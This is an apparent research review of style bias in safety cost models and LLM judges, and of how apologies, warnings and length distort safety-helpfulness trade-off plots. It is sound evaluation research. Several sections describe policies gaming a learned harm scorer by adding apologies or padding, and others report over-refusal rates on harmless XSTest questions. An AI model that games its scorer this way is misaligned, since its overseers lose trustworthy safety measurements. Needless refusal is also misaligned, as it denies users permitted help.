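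The sentiment labels are doubtful. The researchers had two smaller language models label a sample of the data, and these labels agreed closely with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness but much less on sentiment and eloquence, with no correlation in some cases. Given this doubt and the mixture of objectives, the study is a reason to test whether harm scorers are biased toward cheerful language, but not proof that they are.

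### When tone is part of the scale

Some scoring rules count tone on purpose. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI treat judgmental language, which they define as criticism of the user's request or moral values, as a defect of refusals. For requests such as criminal advice, they want a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. For someone who expresses a wish to self-harm, they want an apology that acknowledges the person's emotional state.

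One rating scale, in simplified form, runs from 1 to 7. A short apology with a clear refusal gets 7, and each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, lowers the rating by one point. A scolding refusal therefore gets 6, although it is no more dangerous than a courteous one. A response with disallowed content gets 1, however polite it is.

Mu and colleagues turn such rules into a reward by having a language model estimate the probability that each of a set of statements about the response is true:

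total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability of each statement)

Suppose the statement "the response is judgmental" has a weight of −1 and a probability of 0.9. The response then loses 0.9 points for its tone. This weight is invented, but developers can see and adjust each feature's weight in the actual system too. A cost model gives a single number, so detecting a similar penalty would require a controlled comparison.

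One of their policies also became safer after training with a reward model for helpfulness, although that model's data contained no unsafe requests. They suspect that the data encouraged politeness and that politeness may correlate with safety, but they did not test this. Even if polite policies do tend to be safer, that would not justify giving a polite response with harmful content a better harm score.

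Tone also affects scores on other scales, but not always in the same direction. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a prompt that grades the severity of refusals and puts moralising or scolding in the worst of five grades. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, scores harmlessness from −2 to 2. It reserves the top score for thoughtful, empathetic refusals that explain the risks, and gives 0 to a refusal without an explanation. A long explanation of why a request is wrong could therefore raise a response's score on one scale and lower it on another, depending on whether the grader reads it as helpful or preachy.

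A grading prompt can also make disclaimers affect the verdict by design. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of methods for measuring harm, includes a prompt for grading harm from 1 to 5 (most harmful), and its description of grade 3 mentions that the response lacks necessary precautions or disclaimers. A judge that lowers the grade because of a disclaimer may be following this prompt, whereas the same behaviour was an error under Zhou and colleagues' prompts.

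Tone can also be the harm itself. *SAFER* (2025) analysed the internal activity of a reward model trained on safety preferences and found a component that responds to insulting or derogatory language. In one example, a user asks the model to swear at a friend. The preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected one is a stream of abuse.

Under the labelling rules for Dai and colleagues' cost model, a polite refusal and a scolding one should both count as harmless unless the scolding becomes abusive. But the crowdworkers also ranked responses by harmlessness. When both responses in a pair were plain refusals, they differed little in actual harm, so the crowdworkers may have ranked the more polite one as more harmless.

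## Why might a cost model learn surface cues?

A cost model can lower its training loss by relying on any phrase or topic word that usually accompanies one of the safety labels. Published work supports parts of this explanation, but no one appears to have traced a particular cue from the training data to a cost model's scores.

### How people and AI made PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues built PKU-SafeRLHF from 44,600 prompts, most of them designed to elicit harmful responses. Language models generated 77.6% of the prompts from hand-written examples for each harm category and from safety guidelines that the new prompts had to violate.

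The same three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, generated the safe and harmful responses. The researchers fine-tuned these models to follow instructions instead of using ready-made chat models, partly to keep the training history transparent. In the guard datasets that Feng and colleagues audited, by contrast, safe and harmful responses often came from different models, which ties writing style to the label.

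The way PKU-SafeRLHF pairs responses could also encourage shortcuts. For each first response, the model generated ten candidates for a second. The researchers used a text-similarity network to find the three least like the first response, then chose at random among those that weren't garbled. This probably favours pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. Such pairs also tend to differ in length, opening and layout, and a cost model could use any of these differences to rank them correctly.

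A team of 28 annotators then worked with an AI model to label each response safe or unsafe, mark its harm categories and assign it one of three severity levels, based on how far the harm would spread and who would have to respond to it. They also compared pairs of responses.

Ji and colleagues report that joint human and AI annotation was more consistent than the purely human labelling of their earlier dataset, BeaverTails. But the labels could still have a style bias. If annotators tend to accept the AI's suggestions, they will agree with one another more often and repeat its mistakes. Most of the LLM judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested preferred apologetic responses, so an AI assistant could introduce the same preference into the labels.

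There appears to be no published count of which forms accompany the safe label. Ji and colleagues assess whether a response neutralises the risk in the question. When the question asks for help with a crime, a response can do this by refusing, warning about the law or suggesting a lawful alternative. Apologies and warnings should therefore be common among safe responses, but how common they are among harmful ones matters just as much.

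### When the preferred response is also harmful

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, audited two preference datasets to find clean pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a reward or cost model. GPT-4o-mini labelled every response safe or unsafe, and they kept only pairs whose preferred response was labelled safe and whose rejected response was labelled unsafe. That left 6,962 of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 of 49,388 from Anthropic's data.

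In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected ones were safe. In Anthropic's data the figures were 6.6% and 87.2%. The counts confirm that these are shares of all the original pairs, not of the discarded ones. Every discarded pair has at least one of the two faults, so shares of the discarded pairs would add up to at least 100%, but 82.2% and 2.1% add up to only 84.3%. As shares of all the pairs they fit, because the researchers discarded 84.0% and the remaining 0.3% must have both faults. The same arithmetic gives the full breakdown:

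| Preferred response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but that description fits only the roughly 140 pairs in the last row. In their example, a user wants to hide a license plate in order to steal gas. The preferred response comments on where to hide the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. In most of the other pairs, both responses are harmful, and the annotators may well have picked the less harmful one, as they were asked to.

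The audit also doesn't show that the dataset's own safety labels are wrong, because it used new labels from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini labeled only about 10% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* used a sample of 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, and 466 of them were safe according to the dataset's labels. The two samples may differ, or GPT-4o-mini may apply a stricter standard. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled a harmful response safe. But the 200 responses came from their own models, not from the datasets.

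Harmful preferred responses are a serious problem for DPO because it would train the policy to write them. They do less damage to a cost model. When both responses in a pair are harmful, the model's label terms push both costs above zero, and the ranking only determines which is higher.

Still, in about 82% of these pairs, the ranking can't be based on one response being safe and the other harmful. Sometimes one response is clearly worse, for instance because its instructions are more complete. But when the two are about equally harmful, an added warning or a politer tone might decide the ranking, and the network would then learn to assign a lower cost to responses with that feature. No one appears to have checked how often this happens.

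Training on Anthropic's data can teach a safety scorer to penalise refusals. In one pair, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the refusal is labelled as the rejected response.

### Can ranking push a safe response above zero?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes two criticisms of the cost model from *Safe RLHF*. The first is that the ranking term can outweigh the safety labels. When people compare two safe responses, they still have to call one more harmful, and the ranking term then raises that response's cost.

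The paper's example has two kinds of response, both labelled safe. The safer kind has a fixed cost of −0.9. People always rank the other kind as more harmful, and the question is what cost, C, it ends up with. With N comparisons and K label terms, the part of the loss that depends on C is:

L(C) = −N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

The first term falls as C rises, and the second falls as C drops. The total is smallest where the two pressures balance:

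N × (1 − σ(C + 0.9)) = K × σ(C)

Five responses have five labels but 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 possible comparisons, so N is twice K. The balance point is then a cost of about 0.12, which the paper rounds to 0.1. At that cost, a response that people labelled safe would count as harmful. The imbalance would grow with more responses, because the number of possible comparisons rises faster than the number of labels.

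This conclusion holds only if each label is counted once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues define, every comparison adds a label term for each of its two responses. Ten comparisons therefore add ten label terms for the less safe response, and N equals K regardless of the number of responses. The balance point moves to C = −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero, so the response is still scored as safe.

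The example also depends on the safer response's cost staying at −0.9. If training can change both costs, it can fit both the ranking and the labels. For example, costs of −5 and −10 give a total loss of about 0.01. PKU-SafeRLHF also contains only some of the possible comparisons, about 3.7 per prompt, although about six responses per prompt would allow 15.

A second calculation in the paper has a similar problem. It reports a loss of 12.2 for a safe response with a cost of −0.92 and a harmful one with a cost of 2.61, even though the harmful response correctly has the higher cost. The calculation treats the safe response as the winner of the comparison, whereas Dai and colleagues define the winner as the more harmful response. Under their definition, the loss is only 0.44.

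Ranking can still move a safe response's score closer to zero, and an imperfect network may then give some of these responses scores on the wrong side of zero. But the calculations don't show that the loss itself forces this error.

### Do warning words raise the cost?

The second criticism is that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one of the paper's two main examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says that it can't realistically be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, and it scored 0.80. The other example is the refused request for government data mentioned earlier. The user wanted to get the data through social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the response, which called the practice dangerous and unethical, scored 0.70. Human reviewers considered both responses safe.

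The paper's appendix gives longer versions of these responses and further examples. Six of them appear here with their scores from the rival cost model that the paper proposes. The scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more harmful response.

| Response | Human label | Safe RLHF cost model | Rival cost model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists ways for fictional citizens to evade surveillance | Unsafe | 0.839 | 0.994 |
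| Says a lock can't be picked without a lockpick | Safe | 0.800 | 0.005 |
| Explains how deepfakes are made and detected | Safe | 0.719 | 0.013 |
| Refuses to explain social engineering and warns against it | Safe | 0.700 | 0.354 |
| Says people can't be moved across borders undetected and that trying is illegal | Safe | 0.682 | 0.364 |
| Explains how forensic scientists detect poison | Safe | 0.598 | 0.020 |

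These scores are weak evidence about warning words. The lock response contains neither "dangerous" nor "unethical", yet it scored higher than the refusal that contains both. The cost model also takes the prompt as input, and the user in the social engineering example openly states a harmful aim. Without a controlled comparison, we can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the prompt.

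The rival model also shows the pattern. It scored the two responses that warn against an illegal request at about 0.35, and the other safe responses at 0.02 or less. It still classified the two warnings as safe because their scores were below its boundary of 0.5.

The scale of the quoted scores is also unclear. The cost model of Dai and colleagues returns an unbounded number, with zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers convert rewards to a range from 0 to 1 with the function σ. If they did the same here, a score of 0.70 would correspond to a cost of 0.85, and 0.80 to a cost of 1.39. Either way, both responses would count as harmful. But all six scores lie between 0.59 and 0.84, and the only response that people called unsafe has the highest score. A boundary at 0.82 would classify all six correctly, so the cost model might rank responses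 sensibly but have its boundary in the wrong place, though six examples are too few to tell.

Larger tests in the paper confirm that the verdicts were far too strict, but they don't show why. On the 1,000 test examples, the cost model called all 534 harmful responses unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The researchers also tested the Safe RLHF policy on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful requests. A response was correct if the policy answered a harmless question or refused a harmful request. People judged 221 of the responses to harmless questions and 179 of the responses to harmful requests correct. By the cost model's verdicts, the totals were 18 and 14, or about 7% of each group.

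These results could come from a strong reaction to alarming words, which are common in both groups of prompts, or from a misplaced boundary. Responses on ordinary subjects would help separate the two explanations, because only a misplaced boundary should make the cost model reject those too. The paper includes such responses, for example on the signs of depression and on marketing a business, but gives only the rival model's scores for them.

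There is some reason to suspect the boundary, since Dai et al. and Ji et al. both found that the zero point of their own cost models agreed well with human judgements. It would also be surprising if a policy trained to keep its mean cost low produced responses that mostly scored as harmful, although the difficult prompts could partly explain this.

One comparison in the paper suggests a surface effect more strongly. When the researchers repeated the XSTest evaluation with responses from their own policy, the totals based on the Safe RLHF cost model rose from 18 and 14 to 86 and 51. The human totals barely changed, from 221 and 179 to 225 and 191. The cost model must therefore be reacting to some difference between the two policies' responses that mattered little to the human reviewers. The difference could be wording, but the paper doesn't identify it.

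The rival model's success doesn't identify the cause either. It was trained on the same Safe RLHF data, using only the safety labels, and correctly classified 444 of the 466 safe responses and 526 of the 534 harmful ones. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid most of the errors. But the rival started from Llama 2 Chat, a model with safety training, whereas Dai and colleagues started from the original LLaMA. The improvement could come from the different starting model, from dropping the rankings, or from both.

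### Why warnings and apologies could have opposite effects

If alarming words do raise the cost, they have the opposite effect to apologies, which make many guard models and LLM judges rate a response as less harmful. One scorer could have both tendencies, because a cue's effect depends on which label it usually accompanies.

Suppose the word "illegal" appears in 40 of 100 harmful responses and 20 of 100 safe ones, while an apology appears in 5 of the harmful responses and 50 of the safe ones. The label terms encourage a network to make the cost equal to the logarithm of the odds that a response is harmful. A network that used only these two cues, and treated them as independent, would add log 2, or 0.69, to the cost for "illegal" because it is twice as common in harmful responses. It would subtract log 10, or 2.30, for an apology because apologies are ten times as common in safe ones.

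Warnings may be more common in harmful responses, even though they are a natural part of refusals, because some policies warn and comply in the same response. In one case from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the Safe RLHF policy called money laundering highly illegal and advised against it, then described how to move the money so that no one could trace it. Dai and colleagues collected the training data for each round from the policy at that stage, so responses of this kind could have entered the data with a harmful label. A cost model trained on many of them could learn to associate warnings with harm, which would fit the data but might lead it to give genuine refusals too high a cost. A simple first test of this explanation would be to count warnings in the safe and the harmful responses in the dataset.

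Topic words are also more useful for predicting labels than for predicting rankings. The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they usually share its subject, whereas the labels cover responses on many subjects. So dropping the rankings, as the rival model does, wouldn't by itself stop a network from relying on alarming topics. To discourage that reliance, the rival's developers also built a dataset that includes safe responses with sensitive terms.

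### Do human raters share these tendencies?

No published experiment appears to have asked safety raters to score the same harmful content with and without an apology or a warning. The closest evidence comes from Eiras and colleagues, who found that rewriting a response in another style hardly ever changed the human label. But they used one annotator, who chose between two labels, and a small effect of style would be more likely to show up when people rank two similar responses.

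Ratings of other qualities give more reason for concern. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Safety raters might similarly see less harm in a response that sounds cautious or responsible. The analogy is loose, because finding a factual error often takes outside knowledge, while dangerous instructions may be obvious from the text. It is closer for subtle harms such as misinformation or bad medical advice, where raters also have to judge whether a claim is true.

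If raters share such a bias, comparing a cost model with their labels won't reveal it. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, and 20 of the harmful ones open with an apology. The raters mislabel 10 of those 20 as harmless and get everything else right. A cost model with exactly the same bias agrees with them on all 200 responses but misses 10 harmful ones. One that classifies every response correctly agrees with them on only 190, or 95%, so it looks worse.

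## How do style effects change a safety trade-off plot?

A style effect distorts a trade-off plot when the policies on it differ in that style. If apologies lower the cost score and one policy apologises more than another, it gets a lower mean cost even when their responses are equally harmful. This can wrongly place a policy on the Pareto frontier or push one off it. No one appears to have published a trade-off plot that corrects a cost model's scores for style, so the size of the error in existing plots is unknown.

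### How researchers make the plots

Dai and colleagues published two kinds of reward-and-cost plot for Safe RLHF. The first shows test responses from the initial round, scored with the same reward and cost models used to train the first policy. Each point's colour shows the crowdworkers' safety label, so readers can see where the cost model's scores conflict with those labels.

The second kind compares the starting model with the policies from the three rounds. The researchers built a "unified" reward model and cost model from a balanced sample of all three rounds' preference data, and trained no policy on either one. The unified cost model ranked 70.44% of test pairs correctly and gave 85.83% of responses the right safety label. Using separate models for evaluation stops a policy from exploiting the exact network that scores it. But the unified models could make the same mistakes as the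 training models, because they learned from much the same human judgements. For example, if apologies usually accompany the harmless label in that data, both the training and unified cost models could learn to favour them.

People and GPT-4 also compared the policies' responses directly. Dai and colleagues converted these comparisons into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The difference between two Elo scores gives an expected win rate. From the starting model to the final policy, the harmlessness score rose by 238 points in people's comparisons and 268 in GPT-4's. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would beat the starting model in about 80% and 82% of comparisons, respectively. The helpfulness score rose by 364 points in people's comparisons and 245 in GPT-4's, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. Both sets of comparisons showed improvement on both axes,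 but the gain in helpfulness was much smaller in GPT-4's.

To compare Safe RLHF with other training methods, the paper plots win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of costs. That comparison depends on an LLM judge, and most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested favoured responses with an added apology.

### Plots in 2026

Some newer methods use learned scores both to train a policy and to grade it. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to follow numerical weights for helpfulness and harmlessness in its prompt. During training, the policy wrote two responses, a reward model for each objective picked the better one, and the policy learned from these choices. For the trade-off plot, they ran the policy with 11 sets of weights and calculated its mean score on each objective over the test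 set.

The paper calls the models that score the test responses "oracles", but its appendix lists only one set of reward models, so the same models apparently chose the training responses and graded the results. It reports no human ratings.

The paper also reduces each plot to a single number, the hypervolume. For two objectives, this is the area of the region, starting from a fixed reference point, in which every point is matched or beaten on both objectives by at least one policy. On the safety task, the new method scored 2.70 and the best earlier method 1.54. A style effect can inflate this number. In a made-up example, three policies have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). The area is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If a favoured style adds 0.3 to every harmlessness score, the area becomes 6.9, a 15% gain with no change in content.

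In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) use learned scores to search for the frontier itself. They first train an expert model for each objective. Small networks set how much each expert contributes at each layer, and an evolutionary algorithm produces many variants of these networks. In every generation, the algorithm scores the variants on a fresh batch of prompts and keeps those that add the most hypervolume.

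Kong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an inferior variant survives T generations with probability at most ρ^T, where ρ is below 1. If ρ were 0.8, for instance, the probability after ten generations would be at most 11%. Fresh prompts thus remove variants that were merely lucky on one batch, but they don't remove a style bias that is present in every batch. A variant counts as inferior if its learned scores are worse, so the algorithm could just as reliably discard one with safer content and a less favoured style.

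*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* avoids part of the problem by training policies directly on preference pairs, without a reward or cost model that they could learn to exploit. But it still reports harmlessness as a negated cost. If apologies are common in the preferred responses, the policy may learn to apologise, and a cost model trained on similar pairs may assign its responses a lower cost because of the apologies.

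### A cost model and a small human check

In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used a Safe RLHF cost model on an unusual kind of text. They rewrote about 1,900 school arithmetic problems so that the stories involved things like theft or bomb-making but the calculations stayed the same. Their method steers a model towards safe and correct solutions by adding fixed vectors to its internal activity. The vectors come from pairs of good and bad answers, and the cost model wasn't used to produce them.

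To score a solution, the researchers split it into steps, had the cost model score each step, and added up the scores. The total therefore depends on the number of steps, even if the cost model ignores length. If each step scores −1, three steps total −3 and six total −6, so the longer solution looks safer. If each step scores +0.5, the totals are 1.5 and 3, so the longer solution looks more harmful.

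Adding up step scores also changes what a score of zero means, because harmless steps can offset a harmful one. One harmful step at +2 and three harmless ones at −1 total −1, which would count as safe. Averaging the scores would remove the dependence on the number of steps, but it could still hide a single harmful step.

The number of steps matters because the steered solutions in the published examples are shorter and contain less of the harmful story. The sum could have exaggerated the benefit of steering if the steps had positive costs, or understated it if they had negative costs.

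For the human check, six students marked responses to 200 of the problems as safe or unsafe. By majority vote, they judged 40.5% of one model's original responses safe, compared with 50% after steering. The steered version of this model also had better cost scores in every category except adult content, where the original did slightly better. The students still found content about bombs and explosives in the steered responses, and Basu and colleagues report that the cost scores for bomb-making had not improved either.

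The paper doesn't compare the cost and the human label of each response, so it's unknown how much further the two agreed. The students considered half of the steered responses unsafe, but mean costs can't show whether the cost model flagged the same ones.

The sample was also small. If the 200 original and 200 steered responses were independent samples and steering made no difference, a gap of at least 9.5 points in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. Basu and colleagues call the rise substantial because the students agreed closely with one another, but this agreement doesn't make the sample larger. The rises of 7 to 7.5 points for two other models are better evidence.

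Style and content are hard to separate in this task. According to the paper, the responses became safe because they no longer repeated the harmful words in the problem. The cost model may have reacted to those words, which would be at least partly correct here.

### The error in the gap between two policies

A simple formula shows when style distorts a comparison. Let C(y) be the measured cost of response y, H(y) the cost that its content deserves, and S(y) the amount that style adds or subtracts:

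C(y) = H(y) + S(y)

Take the mean over the responses of policies A and B to the same prompts, then subtract one from the other:

mean C(A) − mean C(B) = [mean H(A) − mean H(B)] + [mean S(A) − mean S(B)]

The first bracket is the real difference in harmfulness, and the second is the error due to style. The error is zero only if the two policies have the same average style term, so even a strong bias doesn't distort the comparison if it affects both policies equally. For example, if every response from both policies opened with the same apology, and the apology always had the same effect, both points would move by the same amount.

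The reward axis can have the same kind of error, so style can move a point along both axes at once. Real scorers also make errors unrelated to style, which would add another term to each formula.

### A trade-off made by length alone

In this invented example, several policies give identical advice but pad it to different lengths. The two scorers react to length as follows:

reward = 1 + 0.01 × length

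cost = −2 + 0.004 × length

| Length in tokens | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 200 | 3 | −1.2 |
| 300 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 |

Without the length terms, all the policies would be at the same point, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The length terms spread the policies with 100, 200 and 300 tokens along a frontier. Each longer policy has a higher reward and a higher cost, so none beats another on both axes. A reader would wrongly conclude that gaining 2.5 points of helpfulness means losing 1 point of safety. At 500 tokens the cost reaches the zero threshold, and any further padding would make this harmless advice count as harmful.

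The reader's mistake depends on whether longer responses get higher or lower harm scores. They get higher scores in most of the available results, though this may be largely due to their content. If each token instead lowered the cost by 0.004, the costs at 100, 200 and 300 tokens would be −2.4, −2.8 and −3.2. The 300-token policy would then beat the two shorter ones on both axes, so padding would look like a real improvement.

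### False frontier points and a misplaced threshold

Apologies can change the order of policies as well as the distance between them. In another invented example, an apology lowers the cost of any response by 0.5. Policy A apologises in 60% of its responses and policy B never does, so A's mean cost shifts by 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3. Based on content alone, B is safer, with a mean cost of −2.2 compared with −2.0 for A. The apologies lower A's measured mean cost to −2.3, so A looks safer than B.

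What this does to the frontier depends on the rewards:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | By content | On the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | 3.0 | B beats A on both axes | Both are on the frontier |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | Both are on the frontier | A beats B on both axes |

Style effects can put a policy on the frontier even when another policy is both more helpful and safer. They can also remove a policy that offers a real trade-off, such as slightly less help for slightly more safety.

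The effective safety threshold also moves, from a content cost of zero to 0.5, but only for responses with an apology. If the content of such a response deserves a cost of 0.3, the response gets −0.2 and counts as harmless.

The same shift in the mean can change some verdicts or none. If 10 of A's 100 responses have content costs between 0 and 0.5, and 6 of those 10 open with an apology, the measured share of harmful responses falls by 6 percentage points. If no responses are in that range, the share stays the same. The mean shifts by −0.3 in both cases.

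Normalising scores can also remove the safety threshold from a plot. Xie and colleagues normalise each score using its mean and variance on a fixed dataset, so zero marks the average score in that dataset instead of the boundary between safe and unsafe. The plot can then show which of two policies scores better, but not whether either is safe. Normalising doesn't reduce a style effect relative to the real gap, because it divides both by the same number.

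They also limit responses to 128 tokens. With the invented slope of 0.004, length could then change the cost by at most about 0.5. But an apology easily fits within the limit, and a response cut off at 128 tokens may be mostly its opening.

### How training makes the error larger

The error can grow when a policy is trained on the score later used to evaluate it. If apologies rise from 10% to 90% of responses during training while the content cost falls by 1.0, the same effect of −0.5 per apology moves the mean style term from −0.05 to −0.45. The measured cost then falls by 1.4, which overstates the real improvement by 40%.

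A rival method trained on a different score may not be rewarded for adding apologies. If it lowered the content cost by 1.2 and left the style unchanged, it would improve safety more but look worse on the plot. The comparison therefore favours the method trained on the same scorer that the plot uses for its safety axis.

A separate evaluation model helps only as far as its biases differ from those of the training model. If an apology lowered the evaluation model's cost by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the rise in apologies from 10% to 90% of responses would still lower the measured mean by 0.24. The unified cost model of Dai and colleagues could have this problem, though no one appears to have checked.

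The incentive to exploit a style effect can also vary along a frontier. Besides Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained policies with a fixed balance between the two scores:

training score = reward − ν × cost

The Safe RLHF paper tested seven fixed values of ν, the weight on cost in the training score, from 0.01 to 100. An apology that lowers the cost by 0.5 raises the score by 0.005 at the smallest value and by 50 at the largest. A curve through the resulting policies could therefore reflect a shift from plain to apologetic responses as well as from helpful to safe ones. The paper's own method adjusts the weight during training, so the incentive to apologize weakens once the mean cost is within its limit.

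Another reason the method of Xie and colleagues could separate policies by style is that part of its training objective encourages responses that reveal which weights the prompt contained. That part doesn't use the reward models' choices, so a distinctive length or opening phrase could satisfy it just as a difference in substance could. The paper reports that the scores for different weights overlap less than with an earlier method, which would be consistent with differences in either style or substance.

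### Different refusals at similar safety

Policies can refuse in different forms and still be about equally safe. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version, each refusal had a standard statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by an explanation of the harm. A second version kept only the explanation, and a third kept only the statement.

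The table shows how often two of the models complied with prompts, according to an LLM judge. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain direct harmful requests. The jailbreak column averages four benchmarks that include disguised or manipulative requests, and the last column covers the harmless questions from XSTest.

| Base model | Refusals in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Jailbreaks | Harmless questions |
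| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and explanation | 2% | 2% | 21% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 20% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 3% | 2% | 25% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and explanation | 1% | 0% | 16% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanation only | 4% | 6% | 15% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement only | 5% | 1% | 27% | 56% |

Removing the statement made little difference on the jailbreak benchmarks. On direct harmful requests, the policies that gave only explanations complied slightly more often, by up to 6 percentage points. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the difference was at most 3 points across all four base models, and neither version was consistently safer. Some of the original gap may come from the first judge, which might misclassify explanations as compliance when they lack an explicit refusal. That judge had classified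 98.33% of 120 validation examples correctly, so any such error is probably small.

The explanation-only policies answered far more of the harmless questions, so they offer a large gain in helpfulness with little or no loss of safety. A cost model that assigns lower costs to responses with refusal statements could hide this. Suppose a refusal statement lowered the cost by 0.5, and one policy always included it on harmful prompts while the explanation-only policy never did. The explanation-only policy's mean cost on those prompts would then be 0.5 higher for the same content. A plot would show a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, although the judges found mostly a gain. Kim and Kim didn't score their policies with a cost model, so this is a prediction.

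A cost model with this bias would also flatter the statement-only policies, which learned the plainest refusals but complied with the most jailbreaks.

The helpfulness axis can have a similar problem, because some responses to harmless questions look compliant but partly refuse or avoid the question. On 550 harmless prompts, people's verdicts agreed better with a strict judging prompt (Cohen's kappa 0.81) than with the guard model WildGuard (0.60) or the judging prompt for harmful requests (0.48). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The choice of scorer can therefore change how helpful a policy looks even though its responses stay the same.

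Training all the policies to write in the same style, to make the comparison fair, can change what they refuse. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation in the training data, the Llama policy answered 44% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 71%. Kim and Kim suggest that the policy learned to associate the fixed opening with refusal, even though the opening doesn't mention refusing.

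### When a plot is still sound

A gap between two policies is reliable if their average style terms are equal. Similar mean lengths and rates of apology make this more likely, but they don't guarantee it. For example, if length has no effect up to 300 tokens and each token beyond that adds 0.01 to the cost, a policy whose responses all have 300 tokens has a mean style term of 0. A policy that writes half its responses with 100 tokens and half with 500 has the same mean length but a mean style term of 1. The whole distribution of lengths matters unless the effect of length is linear.

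A gap can also be too large for style to explain. In the invented examples, each token adds 0.004 to the cost and each apology subtracts 0.5. If two policies differ by 150 tokens in mean length and by 60 percentage points in how often they apologise, style can shift the measured gap by at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A measured gap of 2 then corresponds to a real gap of between 1.1 and 2.9, so style can't have reversed the order of the policies. With a measured gap of 0.5, it could have. Calculating this bound requires measurements of the style effects for the cost model being used, and none appear to have been published. Random variation also adds uncertainty, since Zhou and colleagues found that sampling alone could reorder the policies they ranked.

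Human ratings of the same responses are the best outside check, as long as the raters don't share the cost model's bias. The crowdworkers' labels support the large shift between Dai and colleagues' starting model and final policy, but they are much weaker evidence of a small gap between two neighbouring points. Researchers would need about 430 labelled responses from each policy to detect a difference between 10% and 5% harmful responses by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect).

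## How can the style effect be measured and removed?

Scoring versions of the same response that differ only in style would directly measure how style affects a cost model's scores. Removing the effect is harder. Researchers have developed several corrections for reward models, mostly for helpfulness. Some could make a harm score less accurate, because a response's length can be real evidence of how harmful it is.

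### A test for a cost model

A test can combine methods that researchers have already used on other scorers:

1. Collect responses that people have graded for harm, taken from the policies on the trade-off plot. Include refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and responses that refuse but still help, with some close to the zero threshold.
2. Make a second version of each response that differs in one feature. For an apology, add a fixed sentence to one copy and a neutral sentence of the same length to another, as a control. A script can turn a list into paragraphs without changing the sentences. A change of tone needs a rewrite, so both versions should pass through the rewriter, as in RATE.
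3. Ask people to grade the harm in both versions without telling them which is the original. Leave out the pairs whose grades differ, and report how many there were.
4. Score both versions. A cost model gives the same text practically the same number every time. An LLM judge may not, so it should score each version several times.
5. Subtract the original's cost from the altered version's cost and average over the pairs. Report this mean shift next to the gap between the policies.

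Suppose adding an apology to 200 responses lowers the cost by 0.4 on average, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 / √200, or about 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to −0.29. If policy A apologises in 70% of its responses and policy B in 20%, apologies account for about 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2 of the difference between their mean costs. That is about two-thirds of a measured gap of 0.3, but a tenth of a gap of 2.

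This calculation assumes that an apology has the same effect in every response. If an apology lowers the cost score of harmful answers by 0.8 but doesn't change the score of refusals, an average over both would mislead anyone comparing policies that apologise only when they refuse. The mean shift is therefore more useful with a separate figure for each kind of response.

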